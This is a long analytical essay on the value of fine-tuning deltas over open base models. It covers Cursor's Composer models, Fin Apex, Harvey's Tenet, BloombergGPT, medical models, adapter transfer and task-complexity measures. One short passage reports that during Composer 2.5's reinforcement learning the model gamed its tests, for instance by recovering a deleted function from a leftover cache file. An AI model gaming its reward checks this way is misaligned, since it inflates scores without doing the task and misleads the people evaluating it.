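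A coding model needs to work out what the engineer wants, search a large codebase and make changes in many places. Cursor's RL gave Composer 2 practice at this, with the same tools and a similar mix of requests. Cursor also argues that public benchmarks understate real differences, because their solutions leak into training data and their tasks are narrow. Its example is SWE-bench Verified, on which Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 74.9%.

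Composer 2's CursorBench scores may also overstate its skill. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, writes that Cursor used CursorBench throughout training and evaluation. Developers who keep consulting one test tend to choose methods that do well on it, even if none of its questions enter the training data. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened, because the tasks are private.

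The 25.3 points are probably a fair estimate of how much better Composer 2 was than its base inside Cursor's product. The public benchmarks are a better guide to how much it would help someone who stole the weights and used them elsewhere. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes a similar pattern for Composer 2's successor, Composer 2.5, which placed third on several independent coding benchmarks but first on CursorBench when every model used its default settings.

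### More problems solved in repeated attempts

Cursor also checked whether RL had done more than make the model choose its best existing solutions more often. It used a test called best-of-K, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's K attempts succeeds. If RL only makes the model favor solutions it could already find, its average score should rise while its best-of-K score stays about the same.

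In Cursor's run, both rose throughout RL. Rush takes this to suggest that the model was learning new ways to solve problems. The rise is good evidence that RL widened the range of problems the model could solve in a realistic number of attempts, but it does not prove that the solutions were beyond the earlier model. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try will solve it within 16 tries about 1.6% of the time. If training raises the chance per try to 10%, that figure rises to about 81%, even though the model could already reach the solution before training. Researchers still dispute whether RL teaches models new solutions or makes existing ones more likely. Commercially, a solution that takes a thousand attempts to find is not much better than one the model can't find.

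None of this evidence concerns a small adapter, because Raghavendra and colleagues and Cursor both updated every weight. Cursor reports that, for a model of about a trillion weights, the changes from one RL step to the next compress to a few gigabytes, but the full delta also includes continued pretraining, SFT and all the other RL steps. Composer 2 is evidence that customization can be worth a lot, but it doesn't show whether a LoRA adapter could have held the same improvement.

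### The same base with more training

Composer 2.5 offers a cleaner comparison because Cursor started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights and changed the training. On CursorBench 3.1, which has harder tasks, Cursor lists 31.9% for Kimi K2.5, 52.2% for Composer 2 and 63.2% for Composer 2.5. The gain over the same base therefore grew from 20.3 to 31.3 points. Scores on public benchmarks also rose, from 73.7% to 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 61.7% to 69.3% on Terminal-Bench.

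Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* credits the model's improvement to several changes, including training on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass again. The tests provide the reward, so nobody has to write an example answer. The model sometimes found ways around the problem, and once recovered a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. Such tricks take skill, but they would inflate the reward without making the product better.

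Another change fits the rival view of fine-tuning. When the model made a local mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools. It recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for the next tokens, then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. The teacher was the same model with a better prompt, so the training made permanent a behaviour that the model could already produce when prompted. Even a delta with a large marginal gain can therefore consist partly of behaviour that a prompt could produce.

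Cursor says that its own training and RL account for 85% of the compute that went into Composer 2.5. This figure doesn't measure the delta's share of the value, because training can use a lot of compute and achieve little.

Cursor then announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In July, SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026). A model trained from scratch has no public base, so all its weights are private and the question of what a delta adds to such a base doesn't arise.

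### Fin Apex and the missing base score

About a week after Composer 2 appeared, the customer-service company Intercom announced Fin Apex 1.0, which writes the answers for its automated support agent, Fin. VentureBeat reports that Apex resolved 73.1% of customer issues without human help. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 tied at 71.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed 69.6%. Intercom trained Apex on years of its own customer-service data, using RL that rewarded answers based on the actual outcomes of conversations.

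Fin resolves about two million issues a week, at an average resolution rate of 67%, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each. A two-point lead in that rate would mean about 60,000 more resolved issues a week, or roughly $3 million a year in revenue.

But the two points are Apex's lead over rented models, while the delta's marginal gain is Apex's lead over its own base. Intercom confirms that the base has open weights and that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters, but it won't name the base and hasn't published the base's resolution rate. Its announcements are consistent with an untouched base that would resolve 70% of issues, in which case the delta adds about three points, or one that would resolve 50%, in which case it adds about 23.

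Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* also describes a large customer in the games industry whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning either, because Apex replaced another company's model, most recently Claude Sonnet 4.0. Apex also costs about a fifth as much as using leading models directly, but much of that saving could come from using a smaller open model, regardless of what the delta adds.

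Intercom says it is not naming its base model for competitive reasons and because it plans to change bases over time. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, also calls pretraining "kind of a commodity now". VentureBeat reasonably asks what advantage there is in hiding the base if it is interchangeable. One possible answer is that naming it would save a rival the work of comparing candidates and would let anyone measure how much Intercom had added.

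The company has since renamed itself Fin (Compare the Cloud, *Fin Voice 2 ships with a purpose-built model*). Fin says Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations than Apex 1.0. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better fine-tuning without knowing whether the base model changed between the two versions.

### A legal model with a named base

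Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, has been more open. In August 2026 it introduced Tenet, a version of Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 that it trained by RL with the hosting company Fireworks AI. The main test was Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which a piece of legal work passes only if it meets every item on an expert's list. Fireworks AI's *Post-training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long-horizon legal work* reports that Tenet completed almost twice as many unseen tasks as its base, and Plushcap's summary of the same post gives the rates as 19.7% for Tenet and 10.8% for the base. Tenet also improved on other legal benchmarks not used in its training, which suggests that it learned more than the conventions of a single test.

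Still, the measured gain depends on the test conditions. Kimi reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the unmodified Kimi K3 on its own version of the benchmark, with a minimal harness, and got a pass rate of 26.7%, higher than Tenet's 19.7%. Because the set-ups differ, these figures don't show that Tenet is worse than its base, but they do show that a change of set-up can move the score by more than the 8.9 points in question. Harvey says that Tenet includes improvements to its harness as well as new weights. Noeri, a company that specializes open models for clients, reports in *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) that it beat Claude Opus 5.5 on tasks in law, finance and business operations after improving the data, the harness and the models together. These improvements therefore can't be credited entirely to a fine-tuning delta.

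Harvey's finances suggest that even a modest improvement can have a large effect if it makes a cheaper model good enough to use. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, as customers used more of the models it rented. The margin became positive again after Tenet's launch and other changes to how Harvey used AI. The open base made the saving possible and the delta may have made the base acceptable to lawyers, so each would have been worth much less without the other.

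### Dividing the credit

In Composer 2's original CursorBench result, the base model, Kimi K2.5, scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. Both scores come from the same company and the same harness, which makes it easier to divide credit between the base and the delta. The delta alone would score zero, because it is a set of changes to the base's weights and cannot run without them.

The marginal gain is 61.3 − 36.0 = 25.3 points. On this account, the base gets credit for everything it could do by itself, and the delta gets the rest.

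One could object that this is unfair to the base, since the delta's 25.3 points depend entirely on it. The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, accounts for this dependence. Each contributor's share is the average of what it adds on arrival across every possible order of arrival, and with two contributors there are only two orders.

| Order of arrival | Credit to the base | Credit to the delta |
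|---|---|---|
| Base first, then delta | 36.0 | 25.3 |
| Delta first, then base | 61.3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 48.65 | 12.65 |

This method assigns 79% of the credit to the base and 21% to the delta. Whenever a delta is useless alone, it gets half of its marginal gain, and the base gets its own score plus the other half.

The Shapley value is a sensible measure of how much each part contributed to the finished model, but an owner deciding whether to guard a delta needs to know what a competitor would gain by obtaining it. The competitor can already download Kimi K2.5, so the second row of the table describes a situation that never occurs. Stealing the delta would raise the competitor's score from the base model's 36.0 to 61.3. That gain of 25.3 is the relevant figure, however much credit one thinks Moonshot deserves.

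The answer would change if the base model were scarce. If Moonshot had kept K2.5 private, it could have refused to supply the model, which would have made Cursor's delta worthless. The two companies would have had to bargain over the proceeds. A reasonable place to start would be to average each company's added value over the possible orders of contribution, weighting each order equally.

Revenue also need not rise in proportion to benchmark scores. Customers might pay nothing for a coding agent that succeeds 36% of the time and a good deal for one that succeeds 61% of the time, in which case nearly all the revenue would depend on the delta. But GPT-5.4 scored 63.9 on the same test, so customers who cared only about accuracy had a better option, and Composer 2's appeal lay largely in its lower price. The delta also adds less once a better base model becomes public. The later open model Kimi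 K2.7 Code scored 52.7% on CursorBench 3.1, slightly above Composer 2's 52.2%, so a competitor who could download it would gain no accuracy by stealing Composer 2's delta, although Composer 2 still cost less than a third as much per task as Kimi K2.7 Code.

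## The case that lasting value lies in the base model, the data and the training process

Composer 2's delta became less useful to a competitor once Kimi K2.7 Code appeared, but Cursor still had its coding tasks, tests and training environment, and went on to produce Composer 2.5. People who think the lasting value lies outside the delta would expect this pattern to repeat.

They argue that a customizing company can produce another delta, on the same base or a different one, using what it owns besides the weights: examples from its own work, graders that can tell good answers from bad ones, environments in which a model can practise, and feedback from users. A delta stays fixed once training ends, while public base models keep improving, so its lead over whatever a rival can download for free tends to shrink.

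Thomson Reuters' costs fit this argument, since the final training run accounted for only about 1% of the total. The company could presumably repeat that run if it lost the finished weights. Without the data, the training recipe and the staff who understood them, it could keep using the weights but would struggle to replace them when they went out of date.

### BloombergGPT and the general models

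BloombergGPT, which the financial-data company Bloomberg presented in *BloombergGPT* (2023), is a well-known example of a specialist model that general models soon overtook. *FinGPT* (2023) reports that the model, which had about 50 billion parameters, was trained on 708 billion tokens over 0.65 million GPU-hours, at a cost of $2.67 million. About half of the data was financial text, much of it Bloomberg's own. Bloomberg trained the model from scratch, so there was no fine-tuning delta, but the case still shows how soon a model specially trained on private data can lose its lead.

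BloombergGPT did much better on financial tasks than earlier general models. A few months later, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared its published scores with those of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as of July 2023. For the first four tasks in the table, the large models had some worked examples in the prompt, and the scores are F1, which penalises both missed and false answers. The last row shows accuracy.

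| Task | BloombergGPT | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Small model trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of financial news | 51 | 79 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a particular company or topic | 75.1 | 78.3 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 74.8 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 51.5 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Calculations from financial reports | 43.4 | 59.9 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

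GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks, and by 33 points on the one that needed the most reasoning. BloombergGPT did better only at finding names, where GPT-NeoX, an older general model, did equally well, scoring 61.0. Li and colleagues suggest that the OpenAI models may have won because they were larger.

The last column complicates the argument, because small specialists beat GPT-4 there by 9 points on headlines and 26 on names. The name-finding model owed its score to training examples from documents similar to those in the test. The same kind of model trained on general text scored only 17.2. That gap supports the idea that the data was the valuable part, but the wins over GPT-4 also show that a narrow specialist can stay ahead of a much stronger general model.

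Public tests also can't show what BloombergGPT was worth inside Bloomberg. *FinGPT* notes that it could turn ordinary requests into Bloomberg's own query language, which an outside model would have had less opportunity to learn. *FinGPT* also warns that a financial model quickly becomes outdated and is expensive to retrain. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) finds that research on finance still shows the pattern of 2023, in which special training helps a lot with simple tasks such as classification but doesn't make up for a weaker model in complex reasoning. Its own trial used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

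### Medical models against their own bases

In medicine, a general-purpose model also outperformed specially tuned ones in 2023. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) introduced Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 that uses no medical expertise. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) explains that Medprompt finds solved questions similar to the new one and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. It then asks the new question several times, reordering the answer options each time, and combines the results.

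With a prompting method called Medprompt, GPT-4 made 27% fewer errors on US medical licensing exam questions than the best specialist models, which included Google's Med-PaLM 2. It also got the best score to date on all nine datasets in a standard medical collection. This comparison is useful to a customer choosing between the two products, but it doesn't show how much medical training improved Google's model, because GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 were built on different base models.

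Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, isolated that effect by comparing seven open medical language models with the exact base models they were built from. Most of the developers had continued pretraining on biomedical articles and similar text. Jeong and colleagues chose each model's prompt separately, from up to 110 combinations of format and sample questions, because models are sensitive to prompt wording.

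With three sample questions in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better than its base in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and not clearly different in the other 49.8%. Jeong and colleagues also found that using one fixed prompt for every model, without testing for statistical significance, could make medical training look better than it was.

An extended version, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, covers ten language models and adds questions about real clinical notes. On those questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%. Jeong and colleagues then fine-tuned both members of each pair on training questions for the same tests. The medical models scored an average of 1.6 points higher on medical knowledge but had no advantage on clinical notes.

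For most of these models, a thief would have done about as well by downloading the base model. However, where the developers disclosed their training text, nearly all of it was public, and the base models may well have been trained on much of it already. We can therefore infer little from this result about a delta trained on a hospital's private records. If anything, it suggests that the value of medical training comes from data others lack.

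*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from clinical records, case reports and online consultations. Without examples in the prompt, the medical model Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical scored 33.4 out of 100, while the slightly newer general model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 39.1. Google's medical model, MedGemma-27B, scored 40.8 and its general counterpart, Gemma 3, scored 39.9, but the difference could be due to chance.

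The medical models struggled partly because they did not answer in the required way. With five worked examples, Meditron-70B's score rose from 15.7 to 32.1, a far larger proportional gain than most general models made. Its low first score was therefore probably a poor measure of its medical knowledge.

### Specialists and general models in 2026

The evidence on current medical products is contradictory. Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* that specialized clinical tools had fallen behind general-purpose models, and *Nature Medicine* later published the study. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the published version compares two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

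EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing-exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence. The gap was wider on realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%. The general models also did better on real questions from physicians.

One reviewer of the study's first version wrote in the *Peer Review File* (2026) that it had "fundamental flaws that undermine the validity of its conclusions". Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that the result is still contested and that independent evaluations of these tools are scarce.

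Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found the opposite. They used 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, and 149 practising physicians compared pairs of answers without knowing which system wrote them. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21.1 points.

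OpenEvidence had some advantages in this test. The questions came from its own users, the company ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation. Its accuracy lead shrank on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark created by OpenAI, but was still 14.1 points, so these advantages probably don't explain all of it. Feng and colleagues suggest that general models do well on general tests, while a specialized model can outperform them in the setting it was tuned for. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the two studies.

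Even so, OpenEvidence is a whole product rather than just a model. Its biggest lead, 38.8 points, was in the quality of its sources, which could depend more on the literature it searches than on its weights. Someone who stole only a fine-tuning delta from such a company might get little of what the physicians liked.

Another specialist, Doctorina, had a narrower lead. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina named the correct diagnosis first in 82.0% of them, compared with 57.0% for human physicians. Kimi K3, the open model that Harvey customized for lawyers, came second in diagnosis, and Claude Opus 5 was slightly better than both at planning tests and treatment. A delta has little room to add value when a free base model comes second.

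### Why a delta fits only one base

A better base model threatens a delta partly because the delta often does not work when its owner moves it onto the new base. Adding the same numbers to different weights produces a different computation.

Suppose that a weight in a base model is 2 and its input from the earlier layers is also 2, so the output is 4. A company needs the output to be 6, so training raises the weight to 3, a delta of +1. In the next version of the base model, the input from the earlier layers is 4 and the weight is 1. The output in this case is still 4, but adding the old delta gives (1 + 1) × 4 = 8 instead of 6. The correct delta is now +0.5.

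Training adjusts an adapter's matrices A and B so that the correction BAx, added to the base layer's output Wx, is useful to the layers that follow. A new base changes W, the input x and the following layers, so the old correction may no longer suit any of them.

Sometimes the adapter will not even load on a newer base model. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from Qwen3-1.7B to its successor, Qwen3.5-2B. The new model has 24 layers instead of 28, and its vocabulary grew from about 152,000 tokens to 248,000. Three-quarters of its attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, are of a new type that lacks some of the matrices the old adapter modified.

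### Apple's adapters

App developers faced this problem on Apple's devices, where Apple let them train adapters of about 160 megabytes for the built-in language model. In *Foundation Models adapter training*, Apple tells developers to train a separate adapter for each version of its toolkit, because each toolkit version goes with a particular model. Chen and colleagues count at least three changes to that model between mid-2025 and June 2026.

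Apple's advice to developers fits the view that the data and the process have lasting value. Apple recommends collecting example prompts and responses, from 100 for a basic task to more than 5,000 for a complex one, and creating a standard evaluation to repeat on every version. Developers could reuse both after an update, but they had to replace the adapter.

Then Apple withdrew the feature. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit, the last one, does not work with version 27 of the operating systems. When a developer asked about a successor in the Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread, the reply was that Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27. Protecting an adapter from copying could not keep it usable on the new systems, but a developer who had kept the examples and tests could still use them to customize another model.

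### Carrying a delta to a new base

A delta transfers better when the new base model is closely related to the old one. In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B from those of Meta's instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, without further training. The table gives the gains in percentage points, calculated from their scores.

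| Test | Old delta on Llama 3.0 | Old delta on Llama 3.1 | Llama 3.1's own delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 |

The old delta kept at least nine-tenths of its gain on the first four tests, but on competition mathematics it added only a third as much as Meta's newer tuning. The old delta still worked, and its main weakness was that Meta had since learned to train a better one, which is good evidence for the importance of the training process.

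The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct for particular languages and moved those deltas to the new version too. The Turkish delta raised the score by 15.5 points on the new version, more than the 12.4 it had added on the old one. The Sinhala delta had added 5.7 points on the old version but lowered the new version's score by 0.7. The new version already scored 33.0 in Sinhala without the delta, above the 29.0 that the old one had reached after fine-tuning, so the delta had nothing left to add.

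Lin and colleagues tested when transfer fails by taking the open model OLMo 2 7B at five points in its pretraining and fine-tuning each copy on the same mathematics problems. Adding the fourth copy's delta to the final copy raised its GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the final copy directly. Adding the first copy's delta instead lowered the score to 19.6%. They conclude that transfer works best when two sets of weights are close enough that a model partway between them would still perform well. The badly matched delta was still useful as a starting point for further training, which brought the damaged model to 78.6%.

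Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *ReLoRA* that an old adapter did worse on an updated Llama 3.1 8B than on the original, but better than no adapter. Their method combines the old adapter with information about how the base model has changed, then trains from that starting point. It produces a ready-to-use adapter up to 8.9 times faster than the alternatives they tested.

Even without such methods, retraining can be cheap for an owner who has kept the data. Xu and colleagues estimate that retraining a provider's 2,000 adapters would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, or four per adapter. That would cost about $33,000, or $16 per adapter, at the price per GPU-hour implied by *FinGPT*'s figures for BloombergGPT. An adapter as complex as Cursor's or Harvey's would cost far more, but for many ordinary adapters, the training examples are worth more than the adapter file.

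A thief wouldn't have the examples. Some researchers have tried to do without them by translating the adapter's numbers to suit the new base. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) does this by matching the main directions in the two models' weight matrices, and *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) also presents a method intended to transfer fine-tuning without data or retraining. *GRAFT* (2026) assumes data for the new task is available and uses the old adapter only as a starting point. Chen and colleagues tried another published translation method on Microsoft's Phi models and got 8.9% accuracy, compared with 26.3% for the new base with no adapter.

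Copying the old model's behaviour worked much better. Chen and colleagues wanted a phone to keep its owner's preferences through an upgrade without storing the owner's past choices. They trained adapters to predict which of 15 tags each of 19 people would give a film. At the upgrade, they recorded the probabilities that the old base and adapter gave each tag for a set of films, then trained a new adapter to reproduce them. The table shows the change in accuracy from before the upgrade, in percentage points.

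| Adapter on the new base | Qwen 2B | Qwen 4B | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| General adapter, not personalised | −15.4 | −12.1 | −13.7 |
| Taught by the old model on public films | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
| Taught by the old model on the person's films | +1.9 | +0.6 | −0.3 |
| Retrained on the person's films and tags | +2.4 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

With public films, the new adapter recovered most of the personalization without the person's own data. When Chen and colleagues used an old model without the personal adapter as the teacher, accuracy on the person's films ended 10.6 to 15.0 points below the starting level, so the benefit came from the delta. By contrast, simply copying the adapter to a new version of Qwen3-4B with the same architecture lost 7.2 points, about half of the adapter's lead over the general adapter.

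Choosing among 15 tags is much easier to imitate than a long coding session. In a harder task, writing headlines in a person's style, retraining on that person's own headlines still gave better results. Even so, a delta evidently retains enough of what went into it to help produce a successor, which weakens the claim that only the data and the training process can.

### Time and theft

A new release also doesn't stop anyone from using the old one. Apple controls which model its devices run, but a thief who took a delta for Kimi K2.5 could keep using it with Kimi K2.5 for as long as copies of that base exist. The delta would stop being worth using only when something better became available at a similar price.

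Until then it could earn a lot. By the earlier estimate for Fin Apex, a two-point lead would bring in about $1.5 million in six months, more than three times what Thomson Reuters spent on its final training run. A company that expects its product to be obsolete next year has reason to sell it quickly, but would hardly want a competitor to have it now.

Thomson Reuters regards the final run as 1% of the cost because it has already paid for the rest. But a thief who took the finished model would skip the two years of collecting data, building tests and discarding failed versions. The thief would have no reliable way to keep improving the model, so the advantage might be brief, but the thief would have spent almost nothing to get it.

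The third view is therefore more persuasive about what a company should invest in than about what it can safely let leak. It does imply that most deltas need protection for months, not decades. Personal information is an exception. Chen and colleagues point out that a personal adapter retains what it learned from its user's choices, and a better base model does not make that information less private.

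## How little information turns a base model into a specialist

Whether fine-tuning adds knowledge or only brings it out depends partly on what counts as knowledge. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues avoid that question by measuring how many bits one must add to a base model for it to reach a given score.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

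A task, in their definition, consists of a set of possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. In school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A program's score is its average over the inputs. The complexity of a task T at score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that scores at least δ:

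C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

This program has to be self-contained. To solve 90% of school mathematics problems, it would need everything required to understand English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. The conditional version lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here P_θ is the program with access to the weights. The first quantity minus the second is how much information the model contains about the task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues have no good way to estimate the first for a hard task, so their experiments cover only the second. The second is also the quantity that matters for a secret delta, because a competitor already has the public θ and lacks only P.

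A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that b bits are enough to bring it to a score of δ. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that for many useful tasks that are very complex without the model, a small b is enough for a high δ. The paper sets no threshold for either, on the grounds that there is no principled place to draw the line. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since almost any result fits some choice of b and δ. The useful part is the curve of the best score found at each number of bits.

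### Three ways to write a short program

In the experiments, a program is a Python script and any data it needs. Its size doesn't include software libraries or the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs in three ways.

- **Compressed prompts.** The script places instructions or worked examples in front of each question and leaves the weights alone.
- **Compressed training data.** The script contains examples, fine-tunes the base model on them, and then uses the result to answer questions.
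- **Adapter weights.** The script loads a finished LoRA adapter, stored at 16 bits per weight, or a variant that learns how many bits each part of the adapter needs.

The model compresses the text. A token it assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. When the program contains training data, it decompresses one batch, trains on it, and uses the improved model to decompress the next. Later examples therefore take fewer bits if the earlier ones made them more predictable.

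The best-scoring programs were prompts at the shortest lengths, training data at middle lengths, and adapters at the longest. A compressed set of examples could often achieve more than an adapter of the same size, so an adapter is evidently not a very compact way to store what a model has learned.

No algorithm can compute task complexity in general. All the measurements are upper bounds, because a program much shorter than the one found may also reach the score. They can therefore show that a small amount of information is enough, but not that a large amount is necessary.

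### From half a kilobyte to six gigabytes

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, as they stood at the end of the first stage of pretraining. Without adaptation, the models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of those bits were probably ordinary code. The scripts for the prompting methods took up 3,704 bits. Most of the shortest programs used prompting, and if this one did too, its compressed prompt took up only 654 bits. Similarly, in English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

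Further improvement required much longer programs. Olmo3 32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, some 280 times as long as the one that scored 6.2 points lower. Even the largest programs did not do substantially better.

This is the basis of their reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, who found that a few examples do not bring a model to its best possible score. The definition includes a target score, so the two findings are compatible: a model may need very little information to do well but a great deal to reach its best score. But customers may be paying for the points that take the most information to gain, as with Fin's two-point lead over rented models.

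The same measure shows what each stage of training contributes. With random weights, Olmo3 7B never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the program. The pretrained version reached 67.6% with a program of about 5 × 10⁶ bits, or roughly 600 kilobytes. Pretrained SmolLM3 levelled off at 58.4% and needed a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, to get there. Program size made little difference beyond 10⁴ bits, or 1.25 kilobytes, for the post-trained versions of both models, which their developers had trained to follow instructions and solve problems. Post-trained SmolLM3 reached 82.8%.

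The 6.2 gigabytes is the size of a complete copy of SmolLM3's three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the best program apparently just stored the whole fine-tuned model. That figure doesn't measure how much the model had to learn. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put their largest training set, the one for GSM8K, at 3 × 10⁷ bits. In principle, a program less than a thousandth as long could contain that data, repeat the training and produce the same weights.

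The post-trained models had been trained on data for both GSM8K and the instruction-following test during post-training, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge could explain part of the effect. A company with an unusual private task can't expect a public model's developers to have included training data for it.

### What a new output layer can add

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate style from substance by location within the network. A language model's last layer turns its internal representation of the text so far into a score for every possible next token. They changed only that layer, which could alter the model's choice of words but not how it processed the question. To avoid teaching the model anything new, they trained the layer to imitate the official chat version's next-token probabilities.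 The table shows percentages for Llama 2.

| Model | School mathematics correct | Truthful and informative answers | Harmful answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained only | 3.7 | 34 | 66 |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0 | 66 | 0 |
| 7B, official chat version | 23.0 | 68 | 0 |
| 13B, pretrained only | 6.6 | 23 | 80 |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6 | 55 | 0 |
| 13B, official chat version | 32.4 | 71 | 0 |

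The new layer removed the harmful answers completely, but on average it recovered only 58% of the improvement in mathematics. For example, on a problem about pastry prices, the model with the new layer worked out three subtotals correctly in the chat version's orderly style, but then added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894. The chat version got the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning also improved the model's ability to reason and to combine information from its context.

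Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that training only the output layer is a poor way to find short programs. When they tried it on Olmo3 7B, the programs were longer and less accurate than the alternatives. They also see no reason to expect superficial knowledge only in the last layer. This seems right as a point about information, since a change deep inside a network may take very few bits to describe. But Chen and colleagues' result still counts against the simpler claim that tuning only affects which words a model prefers.

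A new output layer fits only the model it was trained for, so Chen and colleagues also made a version that adjusts the scores of the most likely next tokens. They trained it on the 7B models and attached it to the pretrained 13B model, which uses the same vocabulary. The 13B model's mathematics score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and its share of truthful answers rose from 23% to 55%. A competitor who could see a customized model's token probabilities might therefore copy much of its style, and even move it to a larger model, without obtaining the delta.

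### One bit per weight

Another way to ask how much fine-tuning adds is to compress the delta and see what survives. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, kept only the direction in which each weight had changed. For each weight matrix, they replaced the delta Δ with

Δ̂ = α · sign(Δ)

so that every weight moves up or down by the same amount, α. They first set α to the average size of the changes in that matrix. Then they adjusted it on a small sample of web text until the compressed model's outputs matched the original's as closely as possible. The delta of Llama 2 7B Chat shrank to 1.24 gigabytes, compared with 13.48 for the full model. For the 70B version, the sizes were 8.95 and 137.95 gigabytes.

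Liu and colleagues report almost no drop in performance, which slightly overstates the result. On GSM8K, the pretrained 7B model scored 13.57, the chat version 22.74, and the compressed version 20.24, so compression kept about 73% of the gain. On a test of truthfulness, it kept 94%. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extended the method to several bits per weight and got better results, so the sizes of the changes seem to carry some information.

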